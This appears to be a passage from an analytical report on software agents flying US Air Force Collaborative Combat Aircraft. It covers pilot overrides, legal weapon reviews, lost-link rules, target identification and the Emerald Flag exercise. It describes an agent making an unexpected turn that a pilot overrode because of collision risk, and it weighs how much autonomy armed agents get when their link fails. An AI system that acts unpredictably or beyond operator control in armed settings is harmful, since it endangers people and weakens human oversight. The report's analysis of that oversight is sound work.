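In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Major Greg Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, describes an early flight on which the agent had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn to stay there. This would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and directed the aircraft to a preplanned heading, because another unexpected turn might have caused a collision.

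Search argues that the Air Force is paying for agents that find solutions people would miss, and that operators will waste this ability if they override everything they do not understand. When a patrol area changes, for example, an agent may cut a corner where a human would follow the boundary, and the shortcut may cover more ground. Search has reviewed the three volumes of CCA flying manuals drafted by Air Combat Command and finds no guidance in them on telling a clever solution from a fault.

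He wants a manual on how to supervise agents, whichever aircraft they fly. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent trained in a rectangular area may struggle in an area of another shape. It would also replace gut feeling with the probability that the agent will perform a task correctly, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. He does not want these details in Directive 3000.09, which he thinks is too general for them.

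Such probabilities could help an operator decide whether to override a surprising turn. If nine out of ten surprising turns are useful, an operator who overrides them all gives up nine useful turns to stop one bad one, which is worthwhile only if the bad turn does more than nine times as much harm as a useful turn does good. A bad turn may not do that much harm on an empty patrol route, but it clearly does near other aircraft, where it could cause a collision, so Search was right to step in. His own example supports caution better than tolerance of surprises, because the surprise was a mistake.

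The probabilities would also be hard to obtain. Search suggests using simulators to map how reliably an agent performs each task, but he warns that sensor data may be worse in a real mission. A bug in the latest update could also make an otherwise well-trained agent fail.

He writes that he could land only one drone at a time with a joystick but might manage hundreds on fixed patrols. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to spare attention for only one instruction every five minutes. If the rules required a human confirmation no more than one minute old at launch, a CCA commanded by that pilot could fire for only one minute in five. A longer-lasting confirmation would make the CCA more useful in combat, but the software would be acting on an older decision.

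Search expects agents eventually to handle everything from engine start to the return to base, except choosing targets and using weapons. This limits the conflict between his argument and the case for strict rules, because the agent could surprise its pilot with its flying but would not choose whom to attack. Flying and attacking are not entirely separate, however, since a shortcut across a patrol area might take an armed jet over a border, or into a position from which its missile would pass close to a friendly aircraft.

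### Compliance by design

Lawyers who review a weapon want to know how it will behave, which is difficult if its developers value unpredictable behavior. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of war, requires states to assess whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has a similar policy.

The Lieber Institute uses the term "compliance by design" to mean building legal requirements into a weapon from the earliest stages of development, so that compliance does not depend on the operator's judgement alone. Developers would translate the law into safeguards such as geographical limits, abort functions and logic that distinguishes military targets from civilians, and would record how they tested these safeguards. Reviewers could then predict the weapon's behaviour, understand its recommendations and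 trace each decision.

In this account, Lattice breaks a commander's intent into tasks and proposes actions but does not authorise lethal force. Its display is meant to let the operator verify a target before approving an attack. Separating mission software from the airframe may also help, because standard connections make test data from different suppliers comparable.

These arguments are sounder on how to review a weapon than on how it would behave in combat. The Lieber Institute cites the flight in which the Fury changed software and completed the same mission points under both products. The flight shows that the software was compatible with the aircraft, but not that either product would recognise a civilian aircraft or that an operator would notice if it failed to. Neither part of the analysis gives error rates for targets or for operators' decisions.

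The Lieber Institute adds several caveats. Operators may rely too heavily on the software's advice, especially when they supervise several aircraft in a fast fight. Companies may keep their algorithms secret from reviewers. Jamming can disrupt how the software combines sensor reports, and engineers find it hard to validate software for those conditions. Frequent updates also make it harder to keep the records current, and a review might be out of date within a few months.

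The Lieber Institute calls these systems "human-on-the-loop", a term that often means a machine acts unless a person stops it, but it describes Lattice as waiting for approval. Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes differ in the same way. The Air Force's promise is consistent only with software that waits for approval.

### Lost links and identification rules

The Air Force stated in July that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but no operator can do that while the link is down. Neither the July announcement nor the manufacturers' statements on the two firings specify what the aircraft would do if the link went down.

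The Air Force could forbid a CCA to fire without a link, as it does with the Reaper. Or it could let the aircraft finish an attack that a pilot had already ordered. The directive allows this, and a human would still make the decision to attack but would not control the aircraft after the link was lost. The choice would matter most against an opponent who jams heavily, because under the stricter rule jamming could leave hundreds of armed CCA unable to shoot.

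According to Search, older uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions after losing contact, so their crews know in advance what the aircraft will do. An agent that plans its own route may be harder to predict, which would make it harder for a pilot to find the aircraft again and for an air-defence crew to recognise it as friendly. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference, interrupted communications and weapons authorisation among the things the Air Force still has to test, though this is the outlet's assessment rather than an official list.

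| Subject | Stated in public | Left open in the July announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | A human operator makes it | Whether one decision may cover several targets |
| Firing sequence | The aircraft can carry it out within set parameters | What the parameters are and how long they last |
| Lost link | The operator keeps command "at all times" | Whether an ordered attack continues |
| Identification | Operators ordered an attack on a digital target | What evidence a real target would require |

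The accounts of the firings do not explain who would declare a real track hostile, or whether the CCA would need two independent sources, as F-15C pilots did in 1991. A CCA could rely on identification by the pilot directing it, by a controller or by its own sensors. If it used only a track from the fighter's data link, its agreement with the fighter would add no evidence that the target was hostile.

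An uncrewed jet could also reduce the delay caused by a strict identification rule. In the earlier illustration, a pilot with a missile usable at 20 km had to hold fire for 34 seconds until he could recognise the target at 3 km. If a CCA with a camera flew 17 km ahead of him, he could look at the target through the camera and fire as soon as the target came within range. The Air Force would be risking a $28 million aircraft instead of a crew. But the pilot would need a working link to see the picture, and he would have to be sure that it showed the same aircraft as his radar.

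### Emerald Flag

Most of the American tests described so far involved one CCA or a few aircraft. In July 2026, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCA in combat, flew them with crewed aircraft and in simulated scenarios at Creech Air Force Base, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Australia's MQ-28 had already joined a much larger exercise in the Pacific with fighters, radar aircraft and electronic-warfare jets, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

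The Air Force's own CCA were due to take part in their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. No results were public by 3 December.

Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole CCA chain, as part of an attack with older and newer crewed fighters. He expected it to be small. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio and the target designation button worked properly, and he hoped pilots would begin to trust the aircraft.

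Emerald Flag includes other friendly aircraft, so it could test identification in a way that a flight against a digital target over an empty desert could not. The most useful measurements would be how often a CCA or its pilot designated the wrong aircraft, how old the pilot's order was at each simulated launch, and what the CCA did when its link failed. The Air Force has not announced plans to measure any of these.
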